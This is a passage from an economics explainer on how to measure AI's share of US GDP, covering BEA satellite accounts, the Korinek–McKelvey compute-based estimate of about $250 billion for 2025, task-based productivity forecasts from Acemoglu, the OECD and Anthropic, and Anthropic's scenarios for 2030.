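GDP is $100 in each case, but the AI is recorded in a different place and combined with different things. A customer-service program also needs menus and a customer database, and the tables do not show how much of its price pays for those. The $25 for the code generator is easier to interpret because all of it goes to an AI company. But BEA has no product category that contains only such services, although its tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking.

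Sorting by industry instead of by product does not solve the problem, because AI production is spread over chip factories, software publishers, cloud companies and research laboratories, all of which also do other things. BEA (2026) examines a group of "AI-related industries" in the production account that it compiles with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but this group has the same drawback. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that developers of AI models now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Their share of its value added may be much smaller, because they pay cloud companies for computing.

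### How a satellite account works

BEA measures activities that cut across industries by compiling satellite accounts, which rearrange the official figures around a theme. It has compiled them for travel and tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy (1.8% of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10.0%). *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA can express the results as a share of the economy because it uses data and methods consistent with the official statistics.

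BEA first picks the relevant product categories from the supply and use tables. Some categories are too broad, so it then uses outside data to isolate the relevant part. When it measured the digital economy, for example, it estimated the value of cloud services with figures from IDC, a market research firm. Finally, it uses the tables to work out which industries made the products and how much value added, employment and pay came from making them.

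Suppose an industry sells $200 billion of computing services, 30% of them for AI, and its value added is 60% of its sales. The simplest calculation gives AI $36 billion of value added:

AI value added = industry sales × AI's share of sales × value added per dollar of sales

This assumes that AI services cost as much to produce, per dollar of sales, as everything else the industry sells. AI uses a lot of electricity, so the true figure could be lower.

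Satellite accounts can overlap. Software would belong to both an AI account and the digital economy account, so adding an AI share to the 10.0% would count software twice.

BEA first has to decide what counts as AI. The Census Bureau's definition includes predictive analytics and text analytics, which would cover much of the statistical software that banks and insurers used long before ChatGPT. The OECD's definition is also broad, covering systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. In their 2025 paper, Highfill and colleagues suggest concentrating on chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and R&D, and they leave open whether to include data centre construction. The choice of what to count could easily change the total by more than any error in the data.

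The data have serious gaps too. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. Nvidia and its competitors publish their revenues but do not always separate American from foreign production. BLS counts the data scientists, software testers and database architects in each industry, but these people also do work unrelated to AI, so Highfill and colleagues think the counts might serve as an upper limit. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 of them reported spending on it, but it has not asked consistently since. A related survey found that about 0.5% of private firms had sold AI technologies between 2016 and 2018, but that figure is of little use for measuring the industry now.

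A new satellite account often takes years to build, usually needs money from Congress or another agency, and is hard to keep up to date. The latest estimates on BEA's *Digital Economy* page date from December 2023 and cover 2017 to 2022, so the official figure for the digital economy leaves out almost all of the AI boom.

### BEA's experimental statistics

BEA moved faster on AI than one would expect from that history. In a blog post of 15 June 2026, its director, Arora (2026), promised "groundbreaking experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy" before the end of the year. The statistics have since appeared, and BEA lists them among its recent innovations as experimental statistics on the size of the "SI economy". SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The entry is one sentence long and does not give the size, the definition or the method.

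Arora's post indicates a wider scope than the four areas in the 2025 paper. It mentions data centre construction, the development of algorithms, energy use and "other activities". If BEA counts construction as AI production, its estimate of the AI economy will rise and fall with the amount of building. A data centre would add to the estimate while under construction, before it runs any programs.

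BEA might count the electricity that data centres use as part of the AI economy, along with the value added of the power companies, or it might subtract the electricity as an input. The first approach would measure how much of the economy depends on AI, and the second would measure how much AI companies produce themselves. BEA's total can be compared directly with a private estimate only if both treat electricity the same way.

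### The $250 billion estimate

The estimate of $250 billion for 2025, or 0.8% of GDP, comes from *Measuring the AI Economy*, a 2026 Bank of Canada working paper by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did not write the paper in that role. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

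Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity instead of sales. AI chips have known power ratings, so an estimate of the power that American AI data centres use, together with the mix of chips in them, shows how many hours the chips run. Multiplying these hours by the hourly rent for each type of chip values all AI computing, including what companies do on their own chips, at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

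AI companies use this computing for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer users. Hardly any data exist on the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that each takes half. They treat training as investment in "model capital", a long-lasting asset like other R&D, and value it at the cost of the computing. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing, because AI companies charge a margin for their models and software.

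To turn this into something like GDP, they imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories are on an island. The island sells AI services to the rest of the economy and imports its electricity, labour and chips from it:

AI GDP = training + AI services − electricity − labour

Chips and buildings do not appear in the formula because the island imports them, so their value is added as investment and subtracted as imports.

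| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Less labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The assumption of an equal split has little effect on the estimate. If inference took a quarter of the computing, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $229 billion, and if it took three-quarters, about $273 billion. The assumed rents matter more. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price for each type of chip and hold it constant over time. If actual rents were 20% higher, AI GDP would be about $303 billion.

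They also checked the result against worldwide sales of AI chips and found the two methods broadly consistent after allowing for geography. The growth rates match less well. By the chip-sales method, worldwide spending on AI computing grew by 291% in 2024, twice the rate they estimated for the United States. The rest of the world may have grown faster, or one of the methods may be inaccurate for that year.

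AI GDP differs slightly from the value added of the AI industry, but the two are close enough that AI GDP can be compared with Trump's 25%. Ordinary value added includes wages, which AI GDP excludes because the island imports its labour. Adding back the $11 billion for labour in the table would make little difference, but the table leaves out the pay of the researchers who develop the models, which BEA would count as part of R&D. It also leaves out the profits of American chip designers, though it includes services that companies give away. A conventional sector share that included chips and research staff would probably be higher than 0.8%, but adding them would not bring it anywhere near 25%.

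### Growth of 2,600% a year

AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025 in current prices. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey put the growth at about 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025, so output rose roughly 27-fold each year.

Both rates can be right because the price of a given quality of AI fell so steeply. Korinek and McKelvey measure the fall with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They group models by their scores on standard tests and track the lowest price per token in each group. This price fell by an average of 97% a year, so after a year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But models also gave longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens as a year earlier for the same kind of question. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI after a year (35 divided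 by 2.2).

Spending on inference was about 2.4 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. The quantity of inference, adjusted for quality, was therefore about 39 times as high:

2.4 × 16 ≈ 39

Training output grew more slowly, but still rose almost ninefold. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled, and better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given standard by about two-thirds. Since the two activities have equal weight, overall AI production grew by nearly 2,300%. AI GDP grew even faster because electricity and labour, which the formula subtracts, increased much less than output.

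Statisticians routinely adjust prices for quality. BEA does this in its price index for packaged software, and it recently added quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing. But the usual adjustments are far smaller than the 94% decline Korinek and McKelvey report for inference. Korinek and McKelvey write that even in semiconductors and similar technologies, declines of 20–30% a year count as outliers.

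Such a steep fall makes the real figures hard to interpret. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, slightly more than the entire US economy, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. This is an extreme example of why BEA warns against calculating shares from chained dollars.

As the fruit example showed, growth depends on which year's prices one uses, and for AI the difference is enormous. If we treat AI as a single product, the quantity produced in 2025 would have cost $2.8 trillion at 2024 prices, an increase equal to about 9% of GDP. At 2025 prices, the quantity produced in 2024 would have cost only $9 billion, so the increase was worth $242 billion, or about 0.8% of GDP. BEA's formula averages the growth rates calculated in these two ways, which works well when they are close. Here they are far apart, because one is based on prices from 2024, when AI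 answers were scarcer, and the other on 2025 prices, at which the 2024 answers were worth almost nothing.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvements could have raised real GDP by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if they had passed fully into final output. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that official growth figures are off by nearly that much. Most AI services are intermediate inputs, and a company can save money on them without producing more, as the bank did in the earlier example.

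The main objection to the 2,600% figure is that it measures what AI could do rather than what people gain from it. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a self-published review of the paper, argues for reading the growth rates as signals of productive capacity, not as growth in GDP or welfare. It also proposes publishing AI accounts with a range for each assumption. Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this, acknowledging that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and that people use powerful models for simple tasks. For example, a model that can solve harder mathematics problems is no better at correcting spelling.

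The index also has an error in the other direction. Korinek and McKelvey include a more capable group of models only from the month after it appears, so the index captures later price cuts but not the benefit of having the new models at all. For a company that can now automate a task for the first time, that benefit may be larger than all the price cuts. The economist Jerry Hausman found that BLS overstated the annual rise in telecommunications prices by about 2.3 percentage points by similarly ignoring the introduction of mobile phones.

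Past technologies give some reason to doubt that such errors matter much. Official statistics also understated the fall in semiconductor prices, and economists later asked whether unmeasured digital output explained the slowdown in productivity. They concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain it. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but argue that AI could be different. Better chips helped people work, so the gains depended on how many people there were and how they spent their time. AI might instead replace workers, and companies would then compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI. Its price might then stop falling, and the growth in capacity would show up in GDP.

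The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A company might be willing to pay nearly $60,000 for AI that can do the work of a $60,000 employee. But several AI companies would compete for that customer, and competition tends to push prices towards the cost of computing, whatever the employee earned. The price would stay near $60,000 only if computing were scarce or competition weak. Otherwise most of the gains would go to customers.

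### Free use by households

GDP leaves out most of the value of AI that people use without paying. When a household asks a free chatbot for help with homework, no money changes hands, so consumption does not rise. The electricity the AI company uses to answer is an intermediate input, so it adds nothing to GDP. If the company sold advertising, it would earn some revenue, but advertisers' payments are a business cost, so the household's use would still not appear as consumption.

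Korinek and McKelvey's method captures free use because it measures computing instead of sales, but they do not say how much of their total is free. If a quarter of inference went to free users, it would account for about $41 billion (0.13% of GDP) of the $164 billion of AI services in 2025. This is roughly what the free service would cost at paying customers' prices, so it estimates production rather than how much users benefit.

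Economists can estimate the benefit of a service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. If 100 million people each wanted $20, the value would be $24 billion a year. Korinek and McKelvey think that the benefit of AI to consumers is probably well above recorded revenues, as with many other digital services. But adding such a figure to GDP would not give AI's share, because GDP values other products at their price, even when buyers would have paid much more. Drinking water, for example, enters consumption at the price on the water bill, though people would give up nearly everything they own for it.

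Free AI can reduce GDP while making people better off. Someone who writes a simple contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 gets the contract and keeps the $200, but the lawyer's output falls. Whether GDP falls depends on what the person does with the money and what the lawyer does with the time. Brookings, a Washington research institution, has published a proposal for accounts that would separately identify AI capital, AI services and households' use of time. Time-use data could show how many hours people save by using AI or spend on tasks they used to pay others to do.

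### AI in the international standard

Most countries follow the System of National Accounts, the United Nations' standard for measuring GDP. Its 2025 edition identifies AI as a separate kind of software. Highfill and colleagues took a slightly different approach in January 2025, writing that they did not view AI itself as a type of asset, although AI leads companies to invest in R&D, software and machines. Korinek and McKelvey go further than the standard, suggesting that statistical agencies may eventually want a separate category for trained models.

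A line for AI software would help with the first two of BEA's examples, in which the telecommunications company buys or builds a program it will use for years. Statisticians would still have to decide how much, if any, of a program with one AI feature to count there.

BEA is also working on how to treat data that companies produce for their own use. BEA's *Research Spotlights* describes two papers from May 2026 that propose methods and present experimental estimates for counting such data as a capital asset. AI companies collect and prepare large amounts of data to train their models. Under this change, that work would count as investment and raise measured GDP, even though the companies would be doing the same work as before.

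Neither change would cover AI that companies rent, like the code generator. More and more companies use AI this way, paying by the month or by the token. A country whose businesses rented all their AI from American providers would report almost no investment in AI software, however much they used it.

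## Economists' estimates built up from tasks

To estimate how much firms outside the AI industry gain by using AI, many economists start with individual tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking a contract. The size of the AI industry does not measure this gain. The best-known example, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), estimates that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Other researchers have put larger numbers into nearly the same formula and estimated a gain at least ten times as large.

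### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's 0.66%

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year and spends $50 of it on bookkeeping. If AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, it frees workers and equipment worth $10, which can produce $10 of something else. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 1%, which is bookkeeping's 5% share of output multiplied by the 20% saving. The gain is about the same wherever the freed workers go, because in a competitive economy a dollar's worth of labour adds about a dollar's worth of output at any firm.

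Hulten weights each industry by its sales divided by GDP, and these weights add up to more than 100% because of double counting. Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks, whose shares of value added sum to 100%. The theorem is exact only for small cost savings, which makes some of the larger estimates less reliable.

Acemoglu splits each side of the multiplication in two:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of costs

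Acemoglu takes the exposed share from a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues graded the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, by how far AI could speed them up. On this basis, exposed tasks make up 19.9% of GDP. Firms will not find AI worth its cost in all of them. A study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would pay in only 23% of the tasks where it was technically possible, and Acemoglu applies that percentage to AI in general. This reduces the affected tasks to 4.6% of GDP.

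The labour saving of 27% is the average from two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer service (14%). Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The TFP gain over ten years is

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The estimated gain was 0.71% in an April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes. The difference comes from labour's share of costs, which was 57% in the draft. Acemoglu thinks even this small gain may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right answer depends on context and AI has less to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks reduces his estimate to less than 0.53%.

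GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes new equipment and buildings worth buying. If capital grows in line with GDP, Solow's equation reduces to

GDP gain = TFP gain ÷ labour's share of income

With a labour share of 57%, TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% become GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16%. Acemoglu's highest GDP estimate, which allows for a larger investment boom, is about 1.6% over ten years, or less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

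### Larger inputs, larger results

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion, who shared the Nobel prize in 2025, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France changed three of Acemoglu's four inputs and got a TFP gain almost ten times as large as his. The table shows their changes one at a time, starting from the April draft.

| Step | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
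| Acemoglu's draft | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More tasks exposed | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
| More of them profitable | 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% |
| Larger saving in each | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The first change matters most and has the weakest support. The 60% comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities that jobs require, instead of grading tasks. Because the figure is not a share of GDP, Aghion and Bunel have to assume that exposed work is spread fairly evenly across sectors.

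Their second change is easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23% assumes that AI will never get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had previously, AI would be worth its cost in about half of the exposed vision tasks after ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%. Korinek and McKelvey's 97% annual fall in the price of a given quality of AI is much faster than either rate. But companies also pay to install and supervise AI, and those costs may fall slowly.

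The last change adds back an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu had excluded because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel's estimates of TFP growth range from 0.07 percentage points a year with the most pessimistic inputs to 1.24 with the most optimistic.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of the share exposed to AI is twice Acemoglu's, though both use data from Eloundou's study. That study sorted tasks into five categories, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the category scored 0.5, AI could do 50–90% of each task. According to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), Acemoglu took this score to mean 50% and left the category out, because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon includes it and gets an exposed share of 40%.

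Arnon keeps the 23% figure for profitable tasks and starts with just under 10% of GDP affected and a labour saving of 25%. With a labour share of 57%, these inputs would give a long-run gain of 1.3%. But he expects the affected share of GDP to grow to about 15% and the labour saving to reach 40%. The formula then gives 3.4%, close to his own result of 3.7% for 2075. The gain by 2035 is only 1.5%, because he also multiplies by an adoption rate based on the spread of earlier technologies. The boost to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and later fades to less than 0.04 points.

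At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief replaced the profitability step with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. They first estimated, in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), that AI would add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity growth. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues produced the G7 version that the British government used. They assume that AI raises productivity by 30% in exposed tasks, which make up 50–80% of the work in industries such as finance and 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. For the United States, they expect 30% of firms to use AI intensively by 2034 if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

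They also treat the whole 30% as a gain in TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Acemoglu counts only the labour saved, so he multiplies the gain by the labour share. Without that step, his inputs would give 1.2% instead of 0.66%.

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7%. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of current work in the United States and 18% worldwide. They assumed that around half of firms or more would adopt it within a decade, and that most displaced workers would find other jobs, so their new output would add to AI's. For the United States alone, they projected 1.5 points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The 7% global figure is lower than their US estimate, so applying it to US GDP understates Goldman Sachs's prediction.

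### Claude's estimate of its own usefulness

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used data from real use of the company's AI model, Claude. Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by each task's share of working time and each occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no savings for tasks that did not appear in the sample. It calculated that if everyone adopted AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by an extra 1.1.

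The 80% saving is much larger than most experiments have found. Claude had no data on the time people spent checking or correcting its work after a conversation ended. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. This result supports using Claude to compare tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether the average saving is right.

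The result also depends on how one adds up large savings. Anthropic uses logarithms. A worker who needs 80% less time can do five times as much, and ln 5 is 1.61, so tasks that make up only 11% of wages would be enough to produce the whole 1.8 points a year over ten years. Counting only the hours saved would give 80% of 11%, which is 8.8% over ten years, or about 0.9 points a year. The logarithm is appropriate if lower costs lead customers to buy so much more that they spend as much on these tasks as before. If they want only a little more, the lower figure is closer.

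### Running the formula with newer inputs

Most of these estimates are based on the AI of 2023 or earlier. Eloundou's team graded tasks against that year's language models, and the writing experiment used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall, and Arnon assumes that savings grow, but neither estimate starts from the AI systems of 2026, which can finish many tasks without human help.

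The OECD economists have since raised their estimates. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Its *Supplemental Appendix* reports an average gain of 37% across seven experiments, up from 30% in the G7 study.

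*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) separates AI that helps an expert from AI that works alone. With tasks weighted by their importance in GDP, experts with AI needed 23% less time than experts without it, though the margin of error includes zero. AI systems working alone needed 87% less time. But under a stricter reliability standard, where an AI system must succeed in more of its four attempts for a task to count, it creates less net value than an expert with AI.

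Arnon's exposure estimate of 40% is still a reasonable starting point, though it is probably low by now. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in its earlier data. The table assumes that firms use AI in 50% of exposed tasks after ten years, as Aghion and Bunel do. The first row changes only Acemoglu's figure for labour saving. All rows use a labour share of 57%.

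| Labour saving | Exposed | Used | TFP gain | GDP gain | GDP growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37%, average of experiments | 19.9% | 23% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| 23%, experts helped by AI | 40% | 50% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 0.5 |
| 37%, average of experiments | 40% | 50% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.7 |
| 87%, AI working alone | 40% | 50% | 9.9% | 17.4% | 1.6 |

Better experimental results alone raise Acemoglu's estimate only slightly. It rises substantially only if firms use AI in many more tasks, and it approaches the top of the published range only if AI does those tasks by itself.

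Because the labour share cancels out of the GDP gain, Trump's 25%, read as a gain over a baseline, can be converted into the share of work AI would have to affect. If AI saves 87% of the labour in each task it takes over, it would have to take over 29% of all work, measured by value. If it saves 37%, it would have to help with 68%, which is more than Arnon considers exposed. These figures are rough because Hulten's theorem is less accurate for savings this large.

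The formula easily goes wrong with large numbers, as in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). In the paper's experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time that consultants, analysts and managers needed for a task by 8%. Extrapolating for ten years gives a productivity effect of 175.1%, and multiplying this by 19.9% and 57% gives a total gain of about 20%. But a cost saving cannot exceed 100%, and a worker who produces 175% more per hour saves 64% of the labour in each task. Using 64% gives a gain of 7%, while using logarithms, as Anthropic does, gives about 12%. The calculation also omits the profitability step, and including Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the 7% to 1.7%.

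The next table converts the published estimates to percentage points a year. TFP figures leave out the extra investment that higher productivity brings, but dividing them by a labour share of about 0.6 makes them roughly comparable with the others.

| Estimate | What it measures | Horizon | Result as published | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 10 years | 0.66% | 0.07 |
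| Acemoglu | US GDP | 10 years | 0.9–1.6% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | US TFP and GDP | To 2035 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* (OECD, 2024) | TFP | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 points a year | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 10 years | 0.68 points a year | 0.07–1.24 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD, 2026) | US TFP | 10 years | Up to 0.9 points a year | Up to 0.9 |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 10 years | 7% | 0.7 |
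| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD, 2025) | US labour productivity | 10 years | 0.4–1.3 points a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | 10 years | 1.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Anthropic (2025) | US labour productivity | 10 years | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | US productivity | 10 years | 20% | 1.8 |

### New products, faster research and more investment

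Critics of the task approach point out that it counts gains only on tasks that already exist. An economist who had applied it to electricity in 1900 would have counted the savings on steam power and gas lighting but not the gains from the washing machine. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of work and changes in quality among the things his model omits. The largest gains may also come from reorganising work. Aghion and Bunel recount that early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one rotating shaft. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1910s, once each machine had its own motor and factories could arrange their machines into assembly lines.

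Past technologies give some idea of how much this omission matters, since their effects on growth include any new products and reorganisation they brought. Aghion and Bunel also make this comparison. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom after 1995. Their task formula gives 0.68 points of annual TFP growth, or about 1.2 points of labour productivity growth. The task method's estimate is therefore within this historical range with their inputs, but far below it with Acemoglu's.

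Acemoglu argues that some new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. These tasks could raise GDP while making people worse off, so he thinks leaving them out matters little for estimating welfare. That is reasonable, but a forecast of GDP should include them.

The formula also treats AI only as a way to produce existing goods more cheaply, but AI can help with research too. A one-time cost saving raises the level of GDP and then stops adding to growth, while faster research could raise the growth rate for as long as it lasts. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find signs of this in official data in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. Software and software R&D contributed half of the 2% average growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Their co-author Jonathan Haskel puts AI's long-run boost at up to 1 percentage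 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, in the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

But most software is not AI, and most of those years came before ChatGPT. According to an abstract from the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, past growth already includes a steady stream of computing innovations, machine learning among them, so generative AI has to outdo those innovations to raise growth above its trend. New ideas also need testing. Aghion and Bunel mention that AI has suggested several million possible new materials, each of which someone still has to make and check. The task formula cannot show how fast growth could become if AI automated research itself.

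The objection about investment is partly a matter of definition, since estimates of GDP and labour productivity usually already include the additional capital. Adding the data-centre boom to Anthropic's 1.8 points therefore risks counting the same investment twice. But Acemoglu's rule that capital grows in line with GDP describes the long run. In the short run, companies can invest far more than the rule implies if they expect large returns, as they are doing now.

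Weak competition could reduce the gains. Aghion and Bunel argue that large technology companies first raised growth, then slowed it by discouraging new firms, and that such companies have dominated AI from the start.

### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

A home inspector who writes reports in half the time still has to drive to each house. If a job's tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, the slow ones limit the total. Suppose AI could do 40% of all work instantly and for free, and the other 60% took as long as before. Output per hour would rise by at most two-thirds:

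1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67

The logarithmic version of the formula has no such ceiling, because it assumes that people can partly replace slow tasks with fast ones.

Anthropic tested how much this matters in its 2026 update, using a million Claude conversations and a million requests from companies that build Claude into their own software. It first multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate at the task, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the conversations and 1.0 for the company requests. It then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily workers can do more of one task in place of another. The unadjusted estimate assumes an elasticity of 1.

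| Elasticity of substitution | Ignoring failures | Allowing for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks depend on each other) | 0.7–0.9 points | 0.6–0.8 points |
| 1 | 1.8 points | 1.0–1.2 points |
| 1.5 (tasks can replace each other) | 2.2–2.6 points | – |

Bottlenecks alone can therefore halve the estimate. Nobody knows the right elasticity, and it probably differs between jobs. A teacher cannot replace classroom time with more lesson plans, but a market researcher can write more reports and make fewer phone calls. The success rates come from models older than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, so the deduction for failures should be smaller today.

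The same problem arises between industries. When productivity rises faster in some industries than in others, the fast industries' products become cheaper and often make up a smaller share of spending. The slow industries, such as hairdressing and nursing, come to dominate the economy and hold back its growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues include it in their 2026 model, in which AI still adds as much as 0.9 percentage points a year to growth.

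Economists disagree about how the limits will change as AI improves. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) draws on Acemoglu's point that firms automate easy tasks first, which implies smaller gains from each further step. It also cites Danish records showing little change in earnings or hours among workers who adopted chatbots, despite the large savings found in experiments.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that divides a process into steps, and finds a less regular pattern of gains. The steps people still do are a fixed cost, so better AI brings smaller and smaller savings as long as the firm keeps the same division of work. Once AI is good enough, though, the firm saves money by giving it a longer chain of steps, and the benefit from further improvement can then jump. If many firms behave like this, a few years of small gains are weak evidence that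 later gains will also be small.

### Why the results are not shares of GDP

All of these estimates are gains over a baseline. The share of GDP in the formula is the share of the tasks that AI affects, most of which people will still be doing. In Acemoglu's calculation, those tasks make up 4.6% of GDP, and neither that figure nor the 0.66% gain determines how much AI companies earn.

The size of the AI industry depends on who keeps the savings, but the economy gains the same 0.66% of GDP either way. If competition leaves nearly all the savings to AI companies' customers, the industry can be tiny. If one company controls the technology and charges its customers everything they save, its profits equal 0.66% of GDP and the customers are no better off.

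The AI industry can also be larger than the productivity gain it produces. Korinek and McKelvey put the industry at 0.8% of GDP in 2025, which already exceeds the gain Acemoglu expects after ten years. Both numbers could be right, because nearly half of that 0.8% comes from training models for later use, and much of the rest may replace work that people used to do at similar cost.

Arnon estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, but expects AI to make GDP only 1.5% larger by 2035. The 40% figure is the one most likely to cause confusion, because a politician could misquote it as AI's share of the economy, and it is higher than Trump's 25%.

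## Anthropic's scenario of a $44 trillion US economy

In September 2026, Anthropic published an economic model that extends the task formula to investment, wages and jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030. In the most extreme, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion, a figure that circulated worldwide a month later.

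### Three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. The dollar figures, in 2025 prices, come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions. GDP of $44.4 trillion is 32.4% above the baseline, so the baseline is about $33.5 trillion ($44.4 trillion ÷ 1.324).

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
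|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start of 2030 | $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain over the baseline | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Tasks that AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on work done with AI | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
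| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |

In the model, AI takes over or assists only knowledge work, meaning the jobs of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62% of American workers. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots, so builders, cleaners and drivers keep all their tasks, and this omission is also why the model stops at 2030.

All three paths start in mid-2026 with AI used for 1.4% of all work. Data on the use of Claude suggest that AI affects 14% of tasks, and Korinek and colleagues assume that people use it for a tenth of the work in those tasks. In the extreme scenario the share reaches 30%, so it would have to multiply by 2.4 every year for three and a half years. Korinek and McKelvey found that spending on running AI models grew about that fast in 2025, so the pace is not absurd, but it would have to continue until AI was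 doing nearly half of all knowledge work.

### From tasks to GDP

The productivity gain again approximately follows Hulten's theorem. For the extreme scenario, multiplying labour's share of income (0.6), the share of tasks affected (0.5), the share of that work done with AI (0.6) and the gain in each task (0.8) gives about 14%, compared with an exact solution of 13.4%. The 0.8 is a natural logarithm, meaning that the same spending produces 2.2 times as much work.

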